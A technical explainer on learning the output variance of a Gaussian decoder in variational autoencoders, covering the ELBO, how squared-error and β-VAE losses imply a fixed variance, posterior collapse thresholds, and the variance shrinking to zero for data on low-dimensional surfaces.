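# Learning the output variance of a Gaussian decoder in variational autoencoders

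## What the decoder's variance does in the training objective

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network model that learns the distribution of a set of data, such as photographs or climate measurements, and can generate new examples. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced it in 2013. Its encoder network compresses a data point x of D numbers into a latent code z of only K numbers, and its decoder network turns a code back into data. Diffusion models have since overtaken VAEs at generating images, but many diffusion models still rely on a learned compressor of this type, as Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer note in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026).

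For continuous data, the decoder usually outputs a Gaussian distribution with mean μ(z) and variance σ². The mean is the reconstruction. The variance determines how much reconstruction errors count during training, and users often read it as the model's uncertainty about its output.

### The objective

To generate a data point, one draws a code from the prior p(z), usually a standard normal distribution in K dimensions, and then draws x from the decoder's distribution p(x|z). Averaging over all the codes that the prior could have supplied gives the density of x under the model, the marginal likelihood:

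p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz

Ideally, training would maximise log p(x) over the data. With a neural network inside the integral nobody can compute it exactly, and estimating it from random codes is hopeless in high dimensions, because hardly any of them decode to something resembling x. The encoder gets around this. For each x it outputs a distribution q(z|x) over the codes that could plausibly have produced it, normally a Gaussian with its own mean and variance in each latent dimension. Bandeira and colleagues give the standard derivation: multiply and divide by q(z|x) inside the integral, which turns it into an average over the encoder's codes, then use the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm (Jensen's inequality). The result is

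log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where E averages over codes from the encoder. The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, and it is what training maximises. It falls short of log p(x) by exactly the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true distribution of codes given x, so a better encoder tightens the bound.

The ELBO is a reconstruction term minus a KL term, which measures how far the encoder's distribution departs from the prior and so penalizes storing information in the code. If the encoder gives a dimension of the code mean m and variance s², the penalty for that dimension is ½(m² + s² − log s² − 1) nats, the unit of log-likelihood under natural logarithms. The penalty is zero when the dimension matches the prior (m = 0 and s² = 1) and so carries no information about the data. If the encoder narrows the dimension to a tenth of the prior's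 width (s² = 0.01), the penalty averages about 2.3 nats, provided the codes as a whole still follow the prior.

### The Gaussian log-density and its best variance

Take one shared variance σ² for all D outputs. The log-density inside the reconstruction term is then

log p(x|z) = −‖x − μ(z)‖² / (2σ²) − (D/2) log σ² − (D/2) log 2π

Only the first two terms matter for training. The squared error, divided by 2σ², shrinks as the variance grows, while (D/2) log σ² increases. Without the logarithmic term, increasing σ² would always improve the objective, because it would shrink the squared-error term toward zero. Lu (2026), in a textbook on generative models, labels the logarithm the "confidence" part of the loss. Bandeira and colleagues fold it into a constant, which is correct only when the variance is fixed rather than learned.

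Write S for the total squared error. Differentiating the log-density with respect to σ² gives S/(2σ⁴) − D/(2σ²), which is zero at

σ² = S/D

The best shared variance σ² for a whole training set is the mean squared error, averaged over outputs, data points and codes drawn from the encoder. The KL term does not contain σ², so it does not affect this formula. In *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders*, Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine (2021) base a training method on the formula, computing the variance directly from each batch instead of searching for it by gradient descent.

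A worked case shows the sizes involved. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has D = 784. Suppose the pixels run from 0 to 1 and the decoder reconstructs the image with a total squared error of 7.84, a typical miss of 0.1 per pixel. The reconstruction term, with the 2π constant counted in the logarithmic part, is then:

| σ² | Squared-error part | Logarithmic part | Reconstruction term (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
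| 1 | −3.9 | −720.4 | −724 |
| 0.1 | −39.2 | +182.2 | 143 |
| 0.01 | −392.0 | +1,084.8 | 693 |
| 0.001 | −3,920.0 | +1,987.4 | −1,933 |

The maximum is at 7.84/784 = 0.01, as the formula requires. The log-likelihood can be positive because it is the log of a density rather than a probability, and a narrow Gaussian has a density far above 1 near its centre. If the reconstruction errors stay fixed, underestimating the variance lowers the log-likelihood more than overestimating it by the same factor. A variance ten times too small lowers it by 2,625 nats, and one ten times too large lowers it by 550.

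The reconstruction is the same in all four rows of this example, but the gain from improving it depends on σ². At σ² = 1, removing the squared error would gain 3.9 nats, while encoding two latent dimensions, each to a tenth of the prior's width, would add 4.6 nats to the KL term. If removing the error requires two such dimensions, the optimum is to leave the reconstruction blurred. At σ² = 0.01, removing the same error would gain 392 nats, more than 170 such dimensions would add. The decoder variance therefore determines how much the squared error must fall to justify encoding more information. A large variance can make it optimal for some or all latent dimensions to carry no information, which is known as posterior collapse.

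A learned variance changes this rate as training proceeds. Substituting the best σ² into the log-density gives −(D/2)(log(2π · MSE) + 1), where MSE is the mean squared error. Halving the error then raises the log-density by (D/2) log 2, or 272 nats for the 784-pixel image, whatever the starting error. With σ² fixed at 1, halving a total squared error of 7.84 raises the log-density by about 2 nats, and the next halving raises it by about 1.

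### The gradients

Gradient descent works on the negative log-density. For a single output with value x, mean μ and variance σ², its derivatives are

with respect to μ: (μ − x)/σ²

with respect to σ²: (σ² − (x − μ)²)/(2σ⁴)

The derivative of the loss with respect to the mean is the error divided by the variance, so the same error gives a gradient a hundred times larger at σ² = 0.01 than at σ² = 1. The derivative with respect to the variance is zero when σ² equals the squared error. Gradient descent raises σ² when it is below the squared error and lowers it when it is above.

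Valdenegro-Toro points out in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) that the data supervise the mean directly but contain no labels for the variance, which is learned only from the errors in the predicted mean.

The σ⁴ in the denominator can also make the variance gradient very large when σ² is small. With an error of 0.1, the gradient is about 0.5 at σ² = 1 and −4,500 at σ² = 0.001. Implementations therefore usually have the network output log σ², or optimise log σ² directly, which also keeps σ² positive. The derivative with respect to log σ² is ½(1 − (x − μ)²/σ²), which is about 0.5 and −4.5 in the same two cases.

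### Squared-error training fixes the variance without saying so

Many VAEs have no explicit variance in their code. The decoder outputs a reconstruction, and the loss adds the squared errors to a KL term. But the squared-error loss is, up to an additive constant, the negative log-density of a Gaussian with a fixed variance σ², whose value depends on seemingly minor implementation details.

A β-VAE multiplies the KL term by a factor β. With a unit-variance Gaussian decoder, its loss is S/2 + β·KL, where S is the squared reconstruction error. Dividing this loss by β gives S/(2β) + KL, which is, apart from constants, the ordinary negative ELBO of a decoder with σ² = β. The division leaves the optima unchanged and only rescales the gradients by a constant factor, which a change of learning rate can offset. Tuning β by hand on such a model is therefore equivalent to tuning the decoder variance.

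Rybkin and colleagues relate β to the decoder variance but print the relation as σ² = β/2, which does not follow from their own equations. Their β-VAE loss weights the MSE by D/2 and the KL term by β, while their general loss weights the MSE by D/(2σ²) and the KL term by 1. The ratio of the weights is the same in both losses when σ² = β. The relation σ² = β/2 holds for a loss that uses the squared error without the ½, because that loss already assumes a decoder variance of ½. Kim and Lee (2024), in *Beta-Sigma VAE*, state the general rule: a β-VAE whose loss assumes a constant variance C is equivalent to an ordinary VAE with σ² = β·C. C = 1 therefore gives σ² = β, and C = ½ gives σ² = β/2.

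A factor of two is rarely a serious problem, but averaging is worse. The ELBO sums over the D outputs and the K latent dimensions, but Rybkin and colleagues observed that common implementations average instead. Dividing the squared error by D without changing the KL term multiplies the implied variance by D. The table gives the variance implied by each version of the loss, with an example for D = 784, K = 20 and β = 1.

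| Loss as written in code | Implied σ² | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ½ × summed squared error + β × summed KL | β | 1 |
| Summed squared error + β × summed KL | β/2 | 0.5 |
| Squared error averaged over D + β × summed KL | Dβ/2 | 392 |
| Squared error averaged over D + β × KL averaged over K | Dβ/(2K) | 19.6 |

Values between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25, so the decoder variances in the last two rows are far larger than the pixels could have. A practitioner who meets this problem will typically lower β until the pictures look right, without learning that the loss implied a variance of 392. Rescaling the data has a similar effect because the variance is in squared units of the data. Setting σ² = 1 for pixels that run from 0 to 255 is equivalent to setting σ² ≈ 0.000015 for pixels that run from 0 to 1.

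Some papers still set the weight by hand. *Exploring coupled tropical Pacific variability within a Multi-branch β-Variational Autoencoder* (2026) compresses climate data into 20 latent dimensions with β = 0.0005. Values between 0.01 and 1 concentrated the information in fewer dimensions, as expected if raising β raises the variance and gives accuracy less weight. The decoder variance implied by β = 0.0005 depends on how the squared error is scaled. If the error is summed and halved, σ² = 0.0005, and if it is averaged instead of summed, σ² is D times that.

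This ambiguity also makes published likelihoods hard to compare. In the worked example above, the same trained network scores −724 or 693 nats depending on which variance the evaluator uses. Kim and Lee report log-likelihoods from −10⁶ to 10⁶ across studies whose models look about equally good visually, and they consider comparison across these studies virtually impossible.

Once σ² is learned, it is no longer equivalent to β, because the term (D/2) log σ² now varies. The best variance is the mean squared error whatever the value of β, and β separately controls how closely the codes follow the prior. Rybkin and colleagues found the best samples at β = 1 when the decoder learned its variance, and conclude that tuning β is unnecessary. Kim and Lee disagree, replying that the best σ² is the one that maximises likelihood, whereas the best β depends on what the model is for. On logic alone, Kim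 and Lee are right, since the settings that maximise likelihood need not produce the best-looking samples.

### Fixing the variance is still normal practice

Setting the decoder variance by hand is a known pitfall that a one-line formula can repair, yet the practice persists. Lu (2026) writes that the variance is "often fixed (e.g., set to 1)", with only the mean learned, because learning a data-dependent variance can be numerically unstable and may lead to degenerate solutions. Other recent texts are less specific about the value. Bandeira and colleagues allow a "fixed or learned" variance, and Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe the typical decoder's variance as a small fixed constant. Although still a guess, a small constant is a better one than 1 for pixels between 0 and 1.

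An experiment by Shao, Liu and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Zero-Variance Gradients for Variational Autoencoders*, shows how much a wrong guess for σ² can lower the likelihood. They trained a VAE with a linear decoder on MNIST, which contains 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits, with σ² fixed at 0.01. The reconstructions were sharp, and they concluded that the fixed variance, rather than poor reconstruction, was limiting the likelihood. Their best squared error was 3.011. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, this must be a total per image, which would put the mean squared error per pixel near 0.004. Setting σ² to that mean, with everything else unchanged, would add roughly 134 nats per image to the log-likelihood. The variance was fixed for convenience in a deliberately simple test of a gradient method. Although 0.01 was a sensible choice, it was more than twice the mean squared error.

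### One variance or many

A shared variance implies that every pixel is equally predictable. Alternatively, a variance network, often just a second output of the decoder, can compute a separate σ² for each pixel from the latent code. The squared-error term and the logarithmic penalty then use each pixel's own variance.

Using different variances for different pixels can raise the log-likelihood. Suppose that in the image with a total squared error of 7.84, half the pixels are background with a mean squared error of 0.0001, and the other half, around the strokes of the digit, have a mean squared error of 0.0199. The average is still 0.01, so the best shared variance still gives a log-likelihood of 693 nats. With a separate variance for each half, it rises to about 1,460 nats. Shao and colleagues adopted separate variances after their fixed-variance experiment, reasoning that a fixed variance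 cannot adjust confidence from one pixel to another.

A per-pixel variance has two drawbacks. The gradient with respect to the mean contains 1/σ², so the variance network affects what the mean network learns, and an error in the background now counts 199 times as much as an equal error on a stroke. The variance is also estimated from less data. A shared variance averages over every pixel of every image, while a per-pixel variance averages only over images with nearly the same code, and there may be just one of those. Kim and Lee show that for a single image and a single code, the optimal variance is the squared error of that one reconstruction, however small.

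### Noise uncertainty and model uncertainty

Calling σ² "the model's uncertainty" confuses two kinds of uncertainty. Noise uncertainty, also called aleatoric or data uncertainty, is spread that remains however much data one collects. In Valdenegro-Toro's example, repeated measurements of a table with a ruler differ slightly, and taking more of them does not make any single measurement less noisy. Model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, is doubt about which model is right because data are few or absent. His example is a classifier trained on a hundred dogs and one cat, which does badly on cats because it needs more pictures of them.

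In the Gaussian log-density, a shared variance corresponds to noise of constant size (homoscedastic), and a per-pixel variance to noise that changes with the input (heteroscedastic). But the learned variance reflects more than noise in the data. Lai and colleagues show that for a given encoder the best mean μ(z) is the average of all the data points that could have produced the code z, which is why VAE images tend to be blurry. The differences among those data points add to the squared error, and therefore to σ². A longer code could reduce that part of the variance with no change in the data. A decoder that is too small or too briefly trained to find the best mean adds its own errors to σ² as well.

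The training objective does not ensure that σ² is high where training data are sparse, although model uncertainty should be high there and users who want σ² to serve as a warning usually hope it will be. The reconstruction term evaluates the decoder only at codes that the encoder produces for training data, so the variance network is not trained to match an error anywhere else. At a code far from all of these, σ² depends on how the network happens to extrapolate, and a tiny variance there does not increase the training loss.

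## Linear decoders, where the best variance can be calculated

The formula σ² = S/D gives the best shared variance for a known reconstruction error, but that error depends on the trained networks, and their training depends on σ². With a linear decoder, one can solve for the error and σ² together. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, used this case to calculate when latent dimensions collapse, and then tested how far the result applies to deep networks.

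### The linear model and its solution

The decoder of a linear VAE has mean Wz + b, where W is a D × K matrix, and a shared variance σ². The encoder is also linear, with a mean equal to another matrix times (x − b), and each latent dimension has one variance for all data points.

Because everything is Gaussian, the integral for p(x) has an exact answer, a Gaussian with mean b and covariance WWᵀ + σ²I. Statisticians know this model as probabilistic principal component analysis, and Tipping and Bishop solved it in 1999. Ordinary principal component analysis finds D perpendicular directions in the data, ordered by how much the data vary along each. The variance along direction j is an eigenvalue λⱼ of the data's covariance matrix. The maximum-likelihood solution gives the K latent dimensions to the K directions with the largest eigenvalues and sets

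σ² = (sum of the D − K discarded eigenvalues) / (D − K)

The column of W for a retained direction has length √(λⱼ − σ²), so the model's variance along that direction is (λⱼ − σ²) + σ² = λⱼ, the same as the data's. The model has the same variance, σ², along every discarded direction, so the best σ² is the average of the data's variances along those directions.

In a retained dimension, the encoder's variance is s² = σ²/λⱼ. The KL penalty then averages ½ ln(λⱼ/σ²) nats, so a dimension carries more information the larger its eigenvalue is relative to the decoder variance.

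### An example with four directions

Suppose the data have four dimensions with eigenvalues 4, 1, 0.25 and 0.25, and the code has two. The best σ² is (0.25 + 0.25)/2 = 0.25. The first direction carries ½ ln 16 = 1.39 nats and the second ½ ln 4 = 0.69 nats.

This agrees with S/D, although the divisor looks different. Principal component analysis would reconstruct the two retained directions perfectly and leave a squared error of 0.5, or 0.125 per output. The VAE decodes noisy codes and shrinks its reconstructions slightly toward the mean, which together add an error of exactly σ² in each retained direction. The total squared error is therefore 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 1, or 0.25 per output. Someone who measured the error of noiseless reconstructions would set the variance at half its best value.

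When σ² is fixed by hand, the noise gives the model a variance of σ² in every direction, and the columns of W can only add to it. If σ² exceeds λⱼ, the noise alone has too much variance along direction j, so any use of that direction lowers the likelihood. The model therefore keeps a direction only if its eigenvalue exceeds σ². Lucas and colleagues derive this rule by adding a small amount of direction j to a zero column of W, which raises the likelihood if λⱼ/σ² − 1 is positive and lowers it if negative.

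| σ² | Information in direction 1 (eigenvalue 4) | Information in direction 2 (eigenvalue 1) | Log-likelihood per data point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (best) | 1.39 nats | 0.69 nats | −4.98 |
| 2 | 0.35 nats | 0 | −6.28 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −7.44 |

At σ² = 2 the second direction collapses and the first loses three quarters of its information. At σ² = 5 both collapse.

### Why the KL term is not to blame in the linear case

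The rule above comes from the exact likelihood, which contains no KL term, although many researchers had blamed that term for collapse because it is smallest when the code carries no information. Lucas and colleagues also prove that the ELBO of a linear VAE has no local maxima beyond those of the likelihood. Rotating the columns of W leaves the likelihood unchanged because the prior is the same in every direction. The encoder has a separate variance for each dimension, so it matches the true distribution of codes only when the columns are perpendicular. From any other arrangement, a small rotation toward perpendicular columns tightens the bound and raises the ELBO, so training cannot get stuck there.

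Learning σ² removes the trap in this model. If the example starts from complete collapse, with W = 0, the best σ² is the average of all four eigenvalues, 1.375. The first eigenvalue, 4, is larger than this, so the first direction grows. The best σ² is then the average of the other three eigenvalues, 0.5. The second eigenvalue, 1, is larger than that, so the second direction grows too, and σ² falls to 0.25. Real training changes all the parameters at once, but the same reasoning applies, because the largest remaining eigenvalue exceeds the average of the remaining ones unless they are all equal.

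An empty latent dimension can be harmless. In this example, a third dimension would stay empty because the third eigenvalue equals the best σ². Two dimensions already reproduce the covariance of the data exactly.

### A learned variance combined with a KL weight

Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, add a KL weight β. With σ² fixed, a direction collapses when βσ² is at least its eigenvalue, as the equivalence of β and σ² would suggest. With σ² learned and p directions in use, the best variance becomes

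σ² = (sum of the unused eigenvalues) / (D − βp)

In the example, β = 1 again gives a learned variance of 0.25. Both directions survive for any β below 1.6, only the first survives between 1.6 and about 2.9, and neither survives above that. At β = 2 the learned variance is 0.75, three times its maximum-likelihood value. The extra KL weight makes the reconstructions worse, the larger error raises σ², and the larger σ² further reduces the weight on reconstruction error.

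Wang and Ziyin conclude that learning σ² does not prevent collapse, contrary to Lucas and colleagues, and that an ordinary VAE with β = 1 cannot rule out complete collapse. Their counterexample is data whose eigenvalues are all equal, but such data vary equally in every direction, so a collapsed linear model already matches their covariance. By Wang and Ziyin's formula, this is the only case in which β = 1 leads to complete collapse with a learned variance. The approach of Lucas and colleagues therefore still works for linear models as long as β does not exceed 1. Wang and Ziyin recommend learning σ² with β below 1, which keeps every direction in use but pushes σ² below its maximum-likelihood value, to 0.17 in the example at β = 0.5. If the code has enough dimensions to cover every eigenvalue, the learned variance can go to zero.

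### The threshold in deep networks

The eigenvalue rule also predicts collapse well in nonlinear networks when σ² is fixed. Wang and Ziyin trained networks with five latent dimensions on MNIST at σ² = 1 while varying β. The linear theory predicted collapse thresholds of β = 5.12, 3.74, 3.25, 2.84 and 2.57, and the networks collapsed completely at about β = 5.

The MNIST results of Lucas and colleagues provide a second check of the linear formula, on a different network with 200 latent dimensions. At σ² = 3, three of those five eigenvalues exceed the variance, and the formula gives a KL term of 0.42 nats, compared with 0.6 ± 0.3 for their deep network. At σ² = 10, both the formula and the network give zero.

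Averaged losses can imply variances of 392 and 19.6 for 784-pixel images. Both are far above 5.12, so the theory predicts that on MNIST the code will carry no information about the image.

In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive the threshold for complete collapse without assuming linear networks. They start from the collapsed solution, in which the decoder always outputs the mean of the data and the encoder always outputs the prior, and check whether any small change to the two functions can raise the ELBO. No small change can raise it if σ² exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data covariance or, with a KL weight β, if βσ² exceeds that eigenvalue. The proof treats the data as Gaussian after rescaling, so the criterion is approximate for real images.

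Their experiments nevertheless fit it closely. For synthetic Gaussian data with a largest eigenvalue of 1, the KL term reached zero at σ² = 1. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that they shrank to 8 by 8 grey pixels and standardised, the critical variance was 23.78. They also trained convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with σ² = 1. These collapsed at β ≈ 22.15, which was again the largest eigenvalue.

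Li and colleagues call this a phase transition, physicists' term for a change of state at a critical value, such as freezing. The KL term falls smoothly to zero, where its slope changes abruptly. They leave open whether the dimensions collapse one at a time. For their synthetic data, the linear solution implies that the dimensions do, at σ² of about 0.74, 0.82, 0.90 and 1. At σ² = 0.5, it gives a total KL term of 1.09 nats, compared with 1.11 from the curve Li and colleagues fitted to their trained network.

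### Where the linear theory stops predicting

The main deep experiments of Lucas and colleagues, from 2019, compared fixed and learned variances. They trained networks with two hidden layers on each side and 200 latent dimensions on MNIST, after adding a little noise to the pixels and stretching their range with a logit transform. They counted a dimension as collapsed if its KL term was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of the images. After training, they also replaced σ² with the best value for the finished network. The results are averages over five runs, with the ELBO measured on the training set:

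| σ² during training | ELBO | ELBO after retuning σ² | Collapsed dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10 | −1,450 | −1,098 | 90% |
| Fixed at 1 | −1,022 | −1,018 | 27% |
| Fixed at 0.1 | −3,697 | −1,191 | 3% |
| Fixed at 0.01 | −38,613 | −1,403 | 0% |
| Learned, starting at 10 | −1,022 | unchanged | 74% |
| Learned, starting at 3 | −1,005 | unchanged | 58% |
| Learned, starting at 1 | −1,011 | unchanged | 48% |
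| Learned, starting at 0.01 | −1,031 | unchanged | 23% |

Retuning σ² after training improved the model trained at σ² = 10 by 352 nats but left it 76 nats behind the model that learned its variance from the same starting value. Changing σ² afterwards does not restore information that the encoder has stopped supplying. Training with too small a variance also did lasting harm. The model trained at σ² = 0.1 stored 369 nats in its code, compared with 106 for the model that learned σ² from a starting value of 1, and retuning could not remove the excess.

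The share of collapsed dimensions is a poor guide to model quality in these results. The model with the best ELBO had 58% of its dimensions collapsed, while the models with no collapse were among the worst. Two hundred dimensions were probably more than necessary to model the digits.

The pattern was similar on faces from the CelebA dataset, with convolutional networks and 500 latent dimensions. A model trained at σ² = 10 reached −55,187 after retuning, while one that learned its variance, starting from 1, reached −50,631.

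The linear theory predicts that training with a learned variance reaches the same optimum from any starting value, but this did not hold for the deep networks. When σ² started at 3 or below on MNIST, it always ended between 1.18 and 1.21, but the ELBO varied by 34 nats and the share of collapsed dimensions ranged from 17% to 58%. The final variance therefore did not determine how many latent dimensions were in use.

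The failure is much clearer in an appendix where Lucas and colleagues report results on MNIST pixels without the logit transform. When σ² was learned from a starting value of 30, every run ended with a KL term of zero and σ² = 0.067, the average variance of a pixel. The largest eigenvalue of MNIST is about 76 times that, so in a linear model at that σ² the first direction would have grown at once. Starting from 0.01 gave an ELBO about 1,270 nats higher. Lucas and colleagues saw no significant difference between the two versions of the data for the hypotheses they were testing, but the difference is large for anyone choosing a starting variance.

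KL annealing, which raises the KL weight from 0 to 1 early in training, is a common remedy for collapse. Lucas and colleagues found that it only postponed collapse when σ² was fixed. Fewer dimensions had collapsed after 80 epochs, but they collapsed again once the weight reached 1. Annealing worked better on CelebA when the network also learned σ². This makes sense under the threshold rule, because a low KL weight lets the reconstruction error fall, which lowers σ² and leaves more directions above the threshold when the weight reaches 1.

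### Explanations that do not start from the decoder variance

At β = 1, a completely collapsed model with a learned σ² has a variance equal to the average eigenvalue, which cannot exceed the largest one. If the decoder can represent a linear map, a better solution exists unless all the eigenvalues are equal, so complete collapse with a learned variance is almost always a failure of training.

Dai, Wang and Wipf (2019), in *The Usual Suspects?*, explain how such failures arise. They accept that fixing the variance too high causes collapse, but consider this avoidable because σ² can be learned instead. They focus on bad local minima of the loss, and prove that even a tiny nonlinearity can create one. They pass the linear decoder's output through a function that sets small values to zero and moves larger ones slightly toward zero. For some datasets, the best solution then reconstructs the data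 perfectly, but complete collapse is also a local minimum, even when σ² is learned.

Their proof uses two data points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and one latent dimension. The eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the collapsed variance is 1. A linear decoder would escape collapse because the larger eigenvalue exceeds the collapsed variance, so even a very small weight improves the fit. With the nonlinearity, a very small weight produces an output that is almost always zero, so increasing it barely improves the fit.

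This example limits the claim by Li and colleagues that their criterion does not depend on the architecture. Their analysis assumes that the decoder can make any small change, including a linear one. A real network may be unable to make that change from its current parameters, and can then stay collapsed at a variance well below the threshold. The criterion is therefore more reliable for showing that σ² is too large than for showing that a smaller value will work.

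Dai and colleagues argue that depth makes the problem worse. They trained plain autoencoders, which have no KL term and no sampling noise, on Fashion-MNIST with 1 to 10 hidden layers. The training error fell with depth and then rose, although the deeper networks could represent everything the shallower ones could. Convolutional and residual networks on other image sets followed the same pattern. A VAE built from the same networks reconstructs even less well, so its best σ² stays large, and they prove that above some finite σ² complete collapse has the lower loss. Poor optimisation causes the large variance here, and forcing σ² down by hand would not fix the optimisation. But they used the same training settings for every depth, and some of the deep networks might have done better with different ones.

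Demisse (2026), in *λ-VAE*, starts from the noise that the encoder adds to its mean when sampling a code, which has standard deviation s in each dimension. The KL term pulls s toward 1, the standard deviation of the prior, and only the reconstruction term counteracts this. Demisse shows that if the gradient of the reconstruction term vanishes faster than that of the KL term as s approaches 1, the encoder's distribution in that dimension converges to the prior. The noise also obscures the encoder's signal, so reconstruction gets only slightly worse if the decoder doesn't use the dimension, which further weakens the reconstruction gradient.

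The proposed repair reduces the sampling noise by raising s to a power λ of at least 1 when drawing the code, while the KL term still uses the original s. (This λ is unrelated to the eigenvalues.) Demisse's formula for the power in effect caps the sampled noise variance at the same value for every dimension. In a 30-dimensional code, a cap of about 0.01 reduced the number of collapsed dimensions from 16 to 1 on black-and-white MNIST and from 13 to 0 on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters.

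With this repair, the objective is no longer a lower bound on log p(x), because the KL term describes a wider distribution than the one the decoder's inputs are drawn from. Its values therefore can't be compared with those of an ordinary ELBO. On Omniglot, the cap of 0.01 also made images generated from the prior noticeably worse. A looser cap of 0.16 gave better images than the standard VAE and left one dimension collapsed.

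Demisse's experiments do not test the role of σ², because none of their decoders is Gaussian. In the linear Gaussian model, the two accounts describe the same quantity, because the encoder's noise variance is σ² divided by the direction's eigenvalue. Reducing σ² therefore also reduces the sampling noise, and the objective remains a valid lower bound.

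## Data on a thin surface, where the learned variance goes to zero

In a linear model, the best σ² is the average variance of the data along the directions that the code leaves out. If the data do not vary along those directions, the best σ² is zero. Dai and Wipf (2019), in *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models*, show that the best σ² is also zero with neural networks when the data lie exactly on a curved surface of r dimensions, with r less than D. A circle in the plane is an example with D = 2 and r = 1, because a single angle locates each point.

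Images lie approximately on a thin surface. Dai, Wenliang and Wipf (2021) note in *On the Value of Infinite Gradients in Variational Autoencoder Models* that principal component analysis needs about 100 directions to reconstruct MNIST digits accurately, while a VAE can do so with about 15 latent dimensions. The digits therefore seem to lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the 784 pixels in each image.

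### Why the variance keeps falling

Suppose the decoder has one shared variance, the code has at least r dimensions, and the networks can represent any smooth function. Dai and Wipf first construct a good solution by hand. Its decoder mean maps normally distributed codes to points on the surface that have exactly the distribution of the data. Its encoder mean inverts the decoder, and its encoder variance shrinks in proportion to σ². As σ² goes to zero, the model's density on the surface grows without limit, and the gap between the ELBO and log p(x) closes.

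At a fixed σ², the loss (the negative ELBO) cannot fall below (D/2) log σ² plus a constant, because neither the squared error nor the KL term can be negative. The hand-built solution has a loss below that limit once its own variance is small enough. So for any σ², some smaller value gives a lower loss, and a learned σ² has no optimum above zero.

As σ² goes to zero, the reconstruction error must also go to zero. If an average squared error Δ remained, Δ/(2σ²) would rise faster than (D/2) log σ² falls, and the loss would go to plus infinity. In the limit, the decoder reproduces every data point exactly, despite the noise the encoder adds to the code.

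The proofs assume that the surface can be flattened smoothly onto r-dimensional space and has nonzero probability density everywhere. A circle meets these conditions if we remove a single point, which has zero probability.

### How fast the objective improves

The rate depends on how the encoder's noise affects the reconstruction. Close to the code for a data point, the decoder mean is approximately linear. It can move in only r independent directions, because its output stays on the surface. Let aⱼ be the squared distance that the output moves per unit of movement along latent direction j. Encoder noise of variance s² in that direction then adds aⱼs² to the squared error. The terms of twice the loss that contain s² are

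aⱼs²/σ² + s² − log s²

and they are smallest at

s² = σ²/(σ² + aⱼ)

In an unused direction aⱼ = 0, so s² = 1, which matches the prior. In a used direction s² is close to σ²/aⱼ once σ² is small, so the encoder's variance shrinks in step with the decoder's. Each used direction then adds about σ² to the squared error. Apart from constants, twice the loss has three parts:

| Part of twice the loss | Size when σ² is small |
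|---|---|
| Logarithmic part of the reconstruction term | D log σ² |
| Squared error divided by σ² | r |
| KL term | −r log σ² |

The total is (D − r) log σ² plus a constant. Reducing σ² a hundredfold therefore improves the ELBO by ½(D − r) log 100, or 2.3 nats for each of the D − r dimensions that the surface lacks. For the circle, the reconstruction term improves by 4.6 nats per point and the KL term worsens by 2.3, so the ELBO improves by 2.3. If colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, for which D = 3,072, lay on a surface with r = 20, the reconstruction term would improve by 7,074 nats and the KL term would worsen by only 46, so the ELBO would improve by about 7,000. Another hundredfold reduction would improve it by the same amount.

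The formula σ² = S/D leads to the same conclusion. The total squared error is about rσ², so the best variance for the current networks is (r/D)σ², which is always below the current value. For the circle, it is half the current value, and for the image, less than a hundredth. The encoder then reduces its noise, the error falls, and the best variance falls again. Noise in real data stops this process because it leaves an error that no code of r dimensions can remove.

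Multiplying the KL term by a weight β changes the rate to (D − βr) log σ². Dai, Wenliang and Wipf point out that σ² no longer goes to zero if β exceeds D/r. This threshold is 2 for the circle and about 154 for the image.

### The surface without the density

The rate also favours a code that uses exactly r dimensions. With fewer, some reconstruction error remains and the loss goes to plus infinity. Each dimension beyond r adds ½ log(1/σ²) to the KL term without a comparable gain. Dai and Wipf argued this informally, and *Learning Manifold Dimensions with Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2023) proved it for decoders whose output cannot change arbitrarily fast with the code. At the global optimum, r dimensions carry information, the decoder filters out the noise in the others, and generated points lie on the surface.

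The theory doesn't give a similar guarantee for the density along the surface, meaning how often the model generates each part of it. *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with data that equal 1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3. The data are modeled with two narrow Gaussians of variance σ², one at each value. Giving 1 a weight of 0.2 and −1 a weight of 0.8, instead of the correct weights, lowers the average log-likelihood by only 0.58 nats. Dividing σ² by four adds 0.69 nats, which more than offsets that loss. A Gaussian VAE trained on these data in the paper gave the value 1 a probability of 0.53 instead of 0.7.

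They prove that this can happen on any smooth surface and with any model that assigns a density to the full D-dimensional space. The likelihood can go to infinity while the model converges to any smooth distribution on the surface, including a wrong one, so a very high likelihood is not evidence that the model has learned the right distribution. The theorem does not imply that training must end with a wrong distribution, because in the two-value example the correct weights still give the highest likelihood at each fixed σ² above zero.

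The incentive to correct the density is also weak compared with the incentive to reduce σ². In the image example, correcting an error in the density that loses 5 nats gains no more than reducing σ² by a third of one percent. In *Variational autoencoders in the presence of low-dimensional data*, Koehler, Mehta and colleagues (2021) found errors in the density even with linear VAEs. In one example with r = 6, the largest variances of the data were 16.4 and 9.55, but the trained model generated data with variances of 7.85 and 5.97. Underestimating the largest variance by half loses only about 0.18 nats per data point. Reducing σ² by about 6% gains as much even with D = 12, the smallest D they used for such data.

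### A second model for the density

Dai and Wipf's repair leaves the first VAE as it is and trains another one on its codes. If the first VAE has found the surface but not the density, the codes for the training data do not follow the normal prior as a whole. Codes drawn from the prior then produce the wrong mixture of images, or land where the decoder has had no training. The two-stage model works as follows:

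1. Train a VAE with a learned σ² and at least r latent dimensions.
2. Encode the training data, and train a second, much smaller VAE on the resulting codes.
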